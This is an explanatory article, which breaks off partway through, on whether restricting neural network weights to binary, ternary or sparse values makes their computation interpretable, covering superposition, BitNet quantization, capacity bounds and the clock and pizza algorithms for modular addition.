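# Does restricting a neural network's weights to discrete or sparse values make its computation understandable?

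## What do quantizing and pruning change in a network, and what counts as understanding it?

Quantization and pruning simplify the numbers inside an artificial neural network. Quantization restricts each number to a small set of permitted values, in extreme cases two or three. Pruning deletes many of the numbers, in effect setting them to zero. Engineers use both mostly to save memory, energy and time. A few researchers have also asked whether the simplified networks are easier to understand. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour. The answer depends on which part of the network has become simpler and on what "understand" means.

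### The parts of a network

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection has a weight, a learned number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. For example, a unit with four inputs might have the weights 0.9, −0.2, 0.05 and −0.65. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the inputs are 2, 1, 4 and 1, the sum is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.65 = 1.15. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the unit's activation is 1.15. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input.

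Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention layers move information between token positions, and their feed-forward layers, or MLP layers, transform the information at each position separately. In this literature, a neuron is usually a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, in a small model trained on Python code, that is active on opening quotation marks, single or double.

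The layers of a transformer pass information to one another through a shared vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original input and everything that earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The coordinates of this vector are called residual channels. In the Python model, an early layer writes the type of the opening quotation mark into one channel, and a much later attention layer reads it from that channel.

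A feature is a property of the input that a model represents and uses, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". This definition is informal, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) acknowledges that no one has a satisfying formal definition. A circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. For example, the Python model has a circuit for closing strings. One neuron marks the position of the opening quotation mark and another marks its type. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the quotation mark, then copies its type from the second neuron to the end of the string.

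Few neurons in ordinary language models look as simple as the quotation-mark neuron. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is active on city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. When neurons are too mixed to work with, researchers often train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent a model's activations using many features that are each rarely active. A transcoder uses the same kind of features to represent how a layer turns its input into its output.

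The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in tiny networks, one of which had to store five features in two dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, with three features in two dimensions. Each feature is assigned an arrow of length one, and the arrows start at the origin, 120 degrees apart. Storing a feature of strength t means moving a distance t along its arrow, and reading it back means measuring how far the stored point lies in that arrow's direction. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which makes all three exact. But if all three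 features are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the stored point is at the origin, so no method of reading can distinguish this input from an empty one. This kind of superposition is useful only when the features seldom occur together.

Polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition, as Barez and colleagues also warn. Suppose that two features each have their own neuron, and we then rotate both feature directions together by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so neither feature interferes with the other. A constraint on the weights might therefore make individual neurons less polysemantic without reducing the overlap between features.

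### Making weights discrete

Models usually store each weight in 16 or 32 bits, which is precise enough to treat it as a continuous number. Four bits allow only 16 values. If those values are 0.125 apart, for instance, a weight of 0.43 is rounded to 0.375. Engineers can round the weights after training (post-training quantization) or train the network under the restriction (quantization-aware training).

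Rounding weights after training takes little compute but lowers accuracy when few bits are used, because training did not optimize the model for its rounded form (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023, *BitNet*). In *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that rounding Qwen2.5 1.5B, an open language model, to four bits lowered its average on three benchmarks from 55.72 to 52.15 with one method and to 51.17 with another. Their own model, which has two billion ternary weights and was trained under that restriction from the start, scored 55.01. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in size and training data.

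Rounding a model's weights after training and training it under the restriction raise different questions for interpretability. The rounded model keeps a coarser version of the procedure the original learned, while a model trained under the restriction could in principle learn a different one.

BitNet, from Microsoft Research and its collaborators, is the recipe that recurs most in this discussion. Its binary version computes, for a matrix of weights W,

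W_binary = Sign(W − mean W),

where Sign returns +1 for a positive number and −1 for zero or a negative one. The ternary version comes from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*:

W_ternary = RoundClip(W/γ, −1, 1), with γ = mean |W|.

RoundClip rounds to the nearest whole number, then replaces anything below −1 with −1 and anything above 1 with 1. The published formula adds a tiny constant to γ to avoid division by zero. A weight with three equally likely values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, which explains the name BitNet b1.58 and the common phrase "1.58-bit model".

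We can apply the formulas to the four weights from before. Their mean is 0.025, and subtracting it leaves (0.875, −0.225, 0.025, −0.675), whose signs are (+1, −1, +1, −1). The mean absolute value γ of the original weights is 0.45. Dividing the original weights by γ gives roughly (2, −0.44, 0.11, −1.44), which rounds to (2, 0, 0, −1) and clips to (+1, 0, 0, −1).

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
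|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| Binary | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Ternary | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Pruned to half | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.65 |

A shared scale factor then restores the overall size of the weights. In binary BitNet it is again the mean absolute weight, here 0.45. With the earlier inputs of 2, 1, 4 and 1, the binary unit computes 0.45 × (2 − 1 + 4 − 1) = 1.8, against 1.15 before. The third connection, originally by far the weakest of the four, contributed 0.2 before and now contributes 1.8. A network trained under the restriction will adapt to this, but a binary weight still cannot mark an input as unimportant, as a ternary weight can by being zero. Ma and colleagues say their ternary model is stronger than its binary predecessor because zero weights let it filter features. At three billion parameters, the ternary model had a perplexity (a measure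 of prediction error) of 9.91, slightly better than the 10.04 of a 16-bit model of the same design. At 700 million parameters it was worse, with 12.87 against 12.33.

Training under this restriction is difficult because gradient-based methods adjust each weight according to how the error would respond to a tiny change in it. The sign function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so a tiny change usually has no effect, the gradient is zero, and the weights would never move. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in a 2012 lecture and Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) published in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. The network uses the hard threshold on the forward pass, but on the backward pass the training procedure treats the threshold as if it returned its input unchanged, so the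 gradient passes straight through. The resulting gradient estimate is biased, as Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge, but it gives a direction in which to adjust the weights.

BitNet therefore keeps two versions of every weight during training. A high-precision latent weight accumulates the updates, and the network computes with its binary version. Suppose the third latent weight is 0.05 and each update subtracts 0.03, while the other three don't change. After one update it is 0.02, still just above the mean of the four, so the binary weight remains +1 and only the shared scale factor changes, from 0.45 to 0.4425. After the second it is −0.01, below the mean, so the binary weight becomes −1. Wang and colleagues found that small updates which leave the binary weights unchanged slow training down, and that raising the learning rate was the simplest fix. The model no longer needs the latent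 weights after training.

A "1-bit" model is only partly discrete, because the quantities that flow through it can take many values even when its weights cannot. BitNet rounds its activations to 8 bits, which leaves about 256 levels. It keeps higher precision in the residual connections, the normalization steps, and the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back.

### Removing weights

The simplest pruning rule, magnitude pruning, keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Keeping half of the four example weights gives (0.9, 0, 0, −0.65). The zeros are in the same places as in the ternary version, but the remaining weights keep their exact values.

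As with quantization, engineers can prune a finished model or build the restriction into training. Gao and colleagues built it into training by zeroing all but the largest entries of every weight matrix after each step, keeping fewer entries as training went on. Researchers also prune for an unrelated purpose, to isolate a circuit. They remove units from a trained model as long as it can still do one chosen task, then study what is left. They remove a unit by ablating it, which means holding its activation at zero or at its average value whatever the input.

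Weight sparsity means that most weights are exactly zero, so each unit has few connections. Activation sparsity means that most units are inactive on any given input. Neither implies the other, because a neuron with three incoming connections may be active on every token, while one with four thousand may be active on only a single word. In this field, a dense model is one whose weights are nearly all nonzero. The mixture-of-experts models common in industry are dense in this sense because few of their weights are zero, even though they run only some of their parts on each token.

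Ternary models are only weakly sparse. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, examined 29 of them, the largest with 235 billion parameters, and found that between about 30% and 51.5% of each model's weights were zero. With 40% of its weights at zero, a neuron that could read from 4,096 residual channels would still read from about 2,460. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so such a neuron would read from about four channels.

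### Why simpler weights might be easier to read

The hope is that fewer possible weight values and fewer connections leave less to explain. This combines two arguments that should be considered separately.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (Li, 2024) suggests that restricting weights to two or three values might lead a network to learn a discrete algorithm, like one a programmer might write, instead of the continuous one an ordinary network would learn. The restriction at least shortens the network's description. Two billion ternary weights take up about 0.4 gigabytes, a tenth of what they would at 16 bits each, and a unit with binary weights only adds some of its inputs and subtracts the others.

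The argument from connections resembles an older one in statistics, where people commonly regard a linear model with few nonzero coefficients as easier to interpret than one with many. Gao and colleagues apply this idea to transformers. If a neuron can read from and write to only a few residual channels, training has less opportunity to spread one concept across many channels.

The argument for discrete weights and the argument for sparse weights can apply to different networks. Binary weights are discrete but not sparse, because a weight that must be +1 or −1 can never be zero, so every unit in a layer connects to every unit it could. A heavily pruned network with continuous weights is sparse but not discrete. Applying evidence about one kind of network to the other therefore requires a supporting argument. Neither restriction rules out superposition by itself. Weights of +1 and −1, for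 example, are enough to store two rarely active features in a single dimension.

### Three tests of understanding

Researchers who call a network "interpretable" may have quite different achievements in mind. The evidence on discrete and sparse networks appeals to three.

The plainest standard is that a person can predict the output by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a human who has the input and the weights can step through every calculation in reasonable time. Size matters more here than the kind of model. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) accordingly counts its decision trees as simulatable only after limiting their depth. Large ternary models fail this standard. A person doing one addition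 per second would need around 63 years to process a single token with two billion weights. About 42% of the weights in the two-billion-parameter BitNet are zero, and skipping those reduces the time to 37 years. Barez and colleagues recommend a more lenient test, which measures how much better people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs when they have an explanation of it than when they don't.

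The next test is whether each unit or weight has a short, true description. Lipton calls this property decomposability and gives the example of a decision-tree node that stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Short descriptions are easy to produce but can be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 on an automatic measure of quality. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the test phrases that fitted its description (one labelled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday"), and only half of the phrases that activated it fitted the description.

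The automatic measure had missed this because it used ten text samples per neuron, five of them the samples that activated the neuron most. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong, but "2001" is so rare in ordinary text that ten samples will almost never include it, so the description can still get a perfect score.

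The remaining test is whether the description correctly predicts what happens when one intervenes on the model. If a neuron represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the value it takes on a prompt about another year should change the answer to match. Huang and colleagues ran such swaps and found little or no causal effect. The corresponding experiments for a circuit are ablations. Barez and colleagues distinguish necessity, the share of performance that disappears when one ablates the circuit, from sufficiency, the share that remains when one ablates everything else. They also ask for specificity, which requires that interventions on the circuit leave unrelated behaviours unchanged. These measures are based on the idea of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the unaltered model does, beyond getting the same answers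 on the test task.

A result on one test does not settle the others. A person can compute the output of a binary network of a dozen units for every possible input and still have no idea what the seventh unit is for. A neuron may be active on exactly the phrases that its description picks out even though the model does not use it, which is why Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-2 descriptions by both observation and intervention. Conversely, an ablation can prove that a group of weights is necessary for a task when nobody can say what the group computes. Shi and colleagues make the same point with a finer scale of six kinds of claim about a feature, from the claim that some trace of it is detectable in the activations to the claim that an account of it correctly predicts experiments it was not fitted to. They caution that establishing a higher claim does not necessarily establish the ones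 below it, and that a substitute which preserves a model's behaviour need not reproduce the model's computation.

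## Can simple weights still carry tangled computation?

A network whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1 can still compute something that nobody can follow. If it is large enough, such a network can implement any digital circuit, and it can represent features as overlapping directions almost as well as a network with continuous weights. Removing connections is a stronger restriction because it shortens the description of each unit, but features can still overlap.

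### Building any circuit from three weights

A threshold unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise. When the inputs are also 0 or 1, ternary weights are enough to compute the basic logical operations.

| Operation | Weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AND | +1, +1 | 2 |
| OR | +1, +1 | 1 |
| NOT | −1 | 0 |

Every digital circuit is a combination of these operations. For example, "exactly one of a and b" takes an OR unit, an AND unit, and a third unit with threshold 1 that subtracts the AND from the OR. ReLU units work as well, since ReLU(a + b − 1) is AND and ReLU(1 − a) is NOT, and the rest can be built from those two. A binary network has no zero weights, but it can imitate a ternary one at twice the width by including a copy of every unit. Weights of +1 and −1 on a unit and its copy cancel, and two equal weights act as a single weight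 of double size.

Each unit in such a circuit has a short, true description, such as "outputs 1 when both inputs are 1", but the whole network may have no description much shorter than a full table of its outputs. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, and a function assigns a yes-or-no answer to each, so there are 2^1024 possible functions. Descriptions of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b of them, so almost every function needs about 1,024 bits, as many as the table itself. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove the general version for any system whose behaviour depends on a string of parameters: for almost all functions in a family, the string must be at least as long as the base-2 logarithm of the family's size. With 30 inputs, the table has about a billion entries, and a ternary network would need roughly 680 million weights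 to encode a typical function.

Typical functions in this sense are random tables, which nobody trains a network to compute. The argument shows only that the weight format doesn't guarantee understandable computation. Whether a trained network's neurons can be turned into readable rules is a practical question.

### Random signs are nearly orthogonal

Superposition needs directions that overlap only slightly, and random signs provide them. Each feature gets its own random vector of d signs, each +1 or −1. A layer stores several active features by adding their vectors. The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying each entry of the stored vector by the matching sign in that feature's vector, adding the products and dividing by d. The feature being read contributes 1 to the result if active. Every other active feature contributes its overlap with that feature, x·y/d, where x and y are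 the two sign vectors.

The overlap is usually tiny, because each product of two random signs is itself a fair coin flip between +1 and −1. Call the flips s₁, …, s_d. Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity exceeds a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Applied to exp(λ(s₁ + … + s_d)), for any λ > 0, it gives

P(s₁ + … + s_d > dε) ≤ (cosh λ)^d · exp(−λdε),

because the mean of exp(λs) for a single flip is (e^λ + e^−λ)/2 = cosh λ, and the means of independent flips multiply. Comparing the two power series term by term shows that cosh λ ≤ exp(λ²/2), so the right-hand side is at most exp(dλ²/2 − λdε). This is smallest at λ = ε, where it equals exp(−dε²/2). Large negative overlaps are just as unlikely as large positive ones, which doubles the bound:

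P(|x·y|/d > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2).

With d = 1,024, the typical overlap is 1/√1,024, or about 0.03. Ten other active features add ten such overlaps with random signs, so the noise in a reading is about √10 × 0.03 ≈ 0.1, against a signal of 1. If the layer has 100,000 features, they form about five billion pairs. By the bound, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than 0.22 is below 1 in 25 billion, and the chance that at least one pair does is below 18%. So most random draws produce 100,000 sign vectors in which every pairwise overlap is below 0.22.

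Separating every pair of directions does not by itself ensure that sums of them are readable, as Shi and colleagues caution. Ten overlaps of 0.22 in the same direction, for example, would add up to more than the signal. Here, though, the sums are usually readable. Suppose ten features are active and the next layer counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. The same derivation, applied to 10 × 1,024 coin flips, gives any inactive feature a chance below 3 in a million of exceeding 0.5. Over all 100,000 features, that is fewer than 0.3 false alarms per input on average.

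Continuous weights could hardly achieve a lower average overlap than random signs. Shi and colleagues review a lower bound that Welch published in 1974 on the total squared overlap of any set of unit vectors. For 100,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap must be at least 0.0311, whatever real numbers the vectors contain, and random signs have 0.0313. Precision can reduce the largest overlap between any two vectors by more. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, note that direct random constructions leave a largest overlap of order √(log d/d), and they use finite-field theory to remove the logarithm.

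*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies how many on-or-off features can be active at once while a ReLU layer still reads them correctly, using the same weights that stored them. If features switch on at random, suitable codes for n features in d dimensions let the layer identify the active set with high probability as long as the expected number active is at most of order d/log n. If an adversary chooses which features are active, the guarantees drop to order √d or slightly below. The result for random activity depends on how much the codes overlap and on one overall measure of the weight matrix's size, but it doesn't require any particular precision in individual weights.

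The activations do have to take many values. The sum of eleven sign vectors has a whole number between −11 and 11 in each coordinate, a range that BitNet's 8-bit activations can easily represent.

### Older results on discrete projections and memories

Computer scientists knew long before the current interest in superposition that discrete weights can preserve the geometry of data. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that any n points, regardless of their original dimension, can be mapped into a number of dimensions proportional to (log n)/ε² while changing every squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The standard construction multiplies the data by a dense matrix of random real numbers.

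Achlioptas, in *Database-friendly Random Projections*, proved that much cruder matrices give the same guarantee. Each entry can be +1 or −1 with equal probability, or it can be √3 times a value that is 0 with probability 2/3 and +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each. The second matrix has the format of a ternary layer with a scale factor. If the original coordinates are features, each column is the direction in which the layer writes one feature.

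*Sparse Random Matrices for Dimensionality Reduction* (Mackenzie, 2025) presents Achlioptas's proof. Achlioptas bounds a sum through its exponential, as in the derivation above, and compares the discrete entries with bell-curve (Gaussian) ones. He shows that every even moment of a projected length is at most what Gaussian entries would give, so large errors are no more likely than with Gaussian entries. He also obtains slightly better constants. The worst case for the discrete matrix is a data vector whose entries all have the same size.

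Networks can also store memories in connections that are either on or off. *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) proposed such a network as a better model of memory than the hologram. Every connection starts at 0 (off) and switches permanently to 1 (on) when a pattern activates the neurons at both ends. A neuron recognizes a pattern if all the pattern's active inputs reach it through connections that are on.

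Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs and stores patterns that each activate ten of them at random. After 69 patterns, about half of its connections are on. The neuron recognizes all 69, and it accepts a new pattern by mistake only if all ten of that pattern's connections are already on. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* gives a formula for the probability of this, which here is (1 − 0.99^69)^10, or about one in a thousand. On average, a connection that is on belongs to about 1.4 of the stored patterns, and a reader can't tell which ones from its value of 1. Willshaw later wrote that the group wanted memories that store information "in a nonlocal fashion", whereas someone trying to understand the weights would want it stored more locally.

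Coarse weights do limit how much such memories can store. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, review earlier work on networks that keep learning with binary connections. As these networks grow, the information stored per connection goes to zero if a fixed share of the neurons is active in every pattern, but not if that share shrinks as the network grows. They also find that, in one model, networks of realistic size reached only 20% to 40% of the capacity that the theory predicts for infinitely large ones.

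### What fewer connections change

Unlike coarse weights, sparse weights limit the number of inputs to each unit, which greatly shortens the unit's description. For a neuron that could read from 1,024 residual channels, specifying the incoming weights takes the following numbers of bits:

| Incoming weights | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1,024 connections, 16-bit values | 16,384 |
| 1,024 connections, ternary values | 1,623 |
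| 1,024 connections, binary values | 1,024 |
| 4 connections, 16-bit values | 99 |
| 4 connections, values ±1 | 39 |

A neuron with four precise weights has a description a tenth as long as one with 1,024 binary weights. If the four weights are only signs, choosing four channels out of 1,024 takes about 35 bits and the signs take four more, so nearly all the information lies in where the connections go. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes the same distinction in neuroscience, bounding the information in a synapse by counting its possible strengths and its possible locations. A neuron with four on-or-off inputs also has only 16 possible input patterns, which a person can list, while one with 1,024 such inputs has 2^1024.

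Features can still interfere when the weights have a shorter description. Mackenzie describes a construction by Kane and Nelson in which every feature writes to exactly s randomly chosen channels, with random signs. Two features can interfere only if they write to the same channel. With s = 4 and 1,024 channels, two features share 4 × 4/1,024 ≈ 0.016 channels on average, and about 98.4% of pairs share none. Pairs that do collide usually share one channel out of four, giving an overlap of 0.25, eight times the typical overlap of dense sign vectors. The mean squared overlap is 1/1,024 in both cases, so sparsity concentrates the same amount of interference in fewer pairs.

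Many features can still fit if their channels are chosen carefully. The 1,024 channels can represent the points of a finite geometry with five coordinates, each taking one of four values. This geometry has 87,296 straight lines of four points each, and any two lines share at most one point. If each feature writes to the channels on its own line, 87,296 features can coexist with no overlap above 0.25, although each channel then carries 341 of them.

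This code is less robust than the dense one. With ten random features active and all weights positive, around 36 inactive features would give a reading of 0.75 or more, because three of the active features cross each one's line by chance. *On Sparsity and Sub-Gaussianity in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2024) finds that random projections preserve distances if the share of nonzero weights, multiplied by the effective number of coordinates in which two inputs differ, is large enough. Fewer connections can therefore be removed when only a few features are active at a time, which is also when superposition works best.

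Limiting the number of connections at each feature and each channel restricts superposition in a way that limiting only the total number does not. If 10,240 features each write to four of 1,024 channels, they make 40,960 connections, so an average channel carries 40 features. That is far fewer than the 10,240 it would carry in a dense layer, but the channel still mixes features. If each channel could also receive at most four features, there could be at most 1,024 features that each write to four channels, which is no more than the number of channels.

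### The cost of computing with shared neurons

Storing features is easier than computing new ones from them. The number of features a layer can represent grows exponentially with its width, provided that few are active at once. Adler and Shavit asked how many neurons and parameters a network needs to transform features while they remain in superposition. They studied two families of tasks, computing a given list of pairwise ANDs of the inputs and rearranging the input features into a given order.

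Their lower bound comes from counting, as with the tables of answers above. There are 1,000! ways to rearrange 1,000 features, so specifying a typical rearrangement takes at least log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 bits of parameters. This requires about 5,400 ternary weights, or a square layer at least 74 neurons wide. In general, a network that computes m′ output features needs on the order of m′ log m′ bits of parameters. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits and the depth is fixed, it also needs on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. The bound still holds if the network gets a fixed share of inputs wrong, provided that share is below one half.

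Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons. The basic step uses weights of 0 and 1. Each desired AND gets a random set of neurons, and each of its two inputs, when active, adds 1 to every neuron in the set. A bias of −1 and a ReLU then leave 1 if both inputs are active and 0 if only one is. The sets overlap, so other active features cause some stray activity, which the network removes by averaging over each set and applying a threshold. The finished network's weights come from multiplying several such matrices together, so they are no longer just 0 and 1, but Adler and Shavit show that a constant number of bits per weight is enough on average.

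These results hold only under narrow conditions. The construction assumes at most two active inputs, and the resources it needs grow exponentially as more are allowed. The strongest lower bounds assume that the outputs come in a specified order. Shi and colleagues add that the lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family, so a network built for one task can be smaller. Their example is a construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes all pairwise ANDs of d features readable from a layer whose width grows only as a power of log d. Each neuron sums a random subset of the inputs and adds a bias of −1. This reduction in size is theoretical for present networks, because the relevant factor, (log₂ d)⁸, is about 25 billion for a million features.

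The lower bound is measured in bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 1.58 cuts the available bits by a factor of ten, which a layer could recover by becoming about 3.2 times as wide. Rounding the weights therefore divides the maximum number of features a layer can compute by a constant, and leaves plenty of room for superposition. Heavy pruning can lower that maximum much further, and Adler and Shavit interpret their result as a limit on how far one can sparsify a model without losing abilities.

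### How much remains to describe

At 1.58 bits each, three billion ternary weights can hold up to 0.6 gigabytes, about as much as the plain text of a thousand 100,000-word novels. The zeros in a typical ternary model barely reduce this amount. Even if 51.5% of the weights were zero, the highest share that Georganas and colleagues found, an ideal code would still need 1.48 bits per weight.

If instead only one weight in a thousand were nonzero, and each of these kept a 16-bit value, the positions and values together would take about 10 megabytes, a sixtieth of the ternary model's total. But with only three million working connections, the model could also do correspondingly less, so the comparison does not show that sparsity allows the same abilities to be described in less space.

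File size is also only an upper limit on how long an explanation must be. A network could spread one simple rule over three billion weights, and a single sentence would still describe its behaviour. Most possible settings of the weights have no such short description, but training does not pick settings at random, so a trained network may have one.

### What training finds

The training objective can affect whether a network appears to compute in superposition. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 separate, rarely active inputs. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the advantage to the set-up accidentally mixing the inputs into the training targets.

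Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and varied the loss. The network learned only half of its 100 inputs when they penalized the square of each error. When they instead penalized the fourth power, which punishes large errors much more, it learned all of them about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. To check that these sets of neurons identified the inputs, they moved the activation values of one input onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the network's strongest output switched to the one for the second input.

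Although the weights were unrestricted, those leading into the neurons settled near two values, about 0.34 and −0.02. Replacing these incoming weights with just two numbers, and the outgoing weights with a formula that inverts the incoming ones, raised the loss by only 13%. The best network built around a hand-designed code did about equally well. The incoming weights were thus nearly binary, even though every neuron had at least ten jobs. The network trained on squared errors, which had the same architecture and equally unrestricted weights, did not use any neuron for more than one job.

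## What algorithm does a binary or ternary transformer learn?

A network free to use any weights may learn nearly binary ones and still use each neuron for ten different functions. Li ran the converse experiment, training small transformers restricted to binary or ternary weights and then looking for the algorithm they had learned. Li chose modular addition as the task because other researchers had already worked out in detail how full-precision transformers, which have ordinary continuous weights, solve it.

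### Adding numbers as angles

Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add the numbers 0 to 112 modulo 113 and found that it arranges them around a circle and adds them by rotation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

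The embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector, represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 3.2 degrees apart, so 100 lies at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two positions using the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

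sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

In the example, the angles add up to 477.9 degrees. This is the same position as 117.9 degrees, where 37 lies, so the network never has to subtract 113. The unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible answer, then gives the candidate c a score of

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

The score is 1 for c = 37 and lower for every other candidate. With one frequency the margin is tiny, since 38 scores 0.998, and the network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. The model that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five. If all five count equally, the scores for 100 + 50 are as follows.

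| Frequency k | c = 37 | c = 38 | c = 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 53 (21 ties with it), so the correct one now wins easily.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by examining individual neurons and by intervening on the model. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the values given by the formulas raised the loss, the measure of error used in training, by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores seriously worsened the model's performance, and keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%.

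The model reached this solution slowly. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon answered those correctly while failing on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalization grokking. The model's internal changes were more gradual. It memorized answers for the first 1,400 epochs, built up the clock algorithm until about epoch 9,400, and had shed the memorized answers by about epoch 14,000. Nanda and colleagues attribute the last step to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, because the clock algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorization does. Their models did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization.

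### The pizza variant

A circular embedding does not prove that a network uses the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues described an alternative, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. The score for c becomes

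|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

This requires absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, whereas the clock algorithm requires multiplication. The pizza algorithm has trouble when two points are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. For the inputs 100 and 50, the extra factor is only 0.18 at frequency 1 but 0.82 at frequency 14, so copies of the algorithm at different frequencies can compensate for one another.

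Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on addition modulo 59. When they isolated single circles in a transformer with constant attention weights, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A transformer with ordinary attention behaved more like a clock. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of that analysis for later.

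Later work disputes how different the clock and pizza algorithms are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the original clock and pizza models and grouped the neurons by frequency. In both models, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons, and the points formed the disc expected from the pizza algorithm. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats the two as versions of one procedure. Each group of neurons raises the scores of a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, about four apart for one group in the modulo-59 pizza model, and the sets overlap at the correct answer.

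### Li's experiment

Li hypothesised that discrete weights might favour the kind of algorithm a programmer would write. For this task, a programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum reaches 113.

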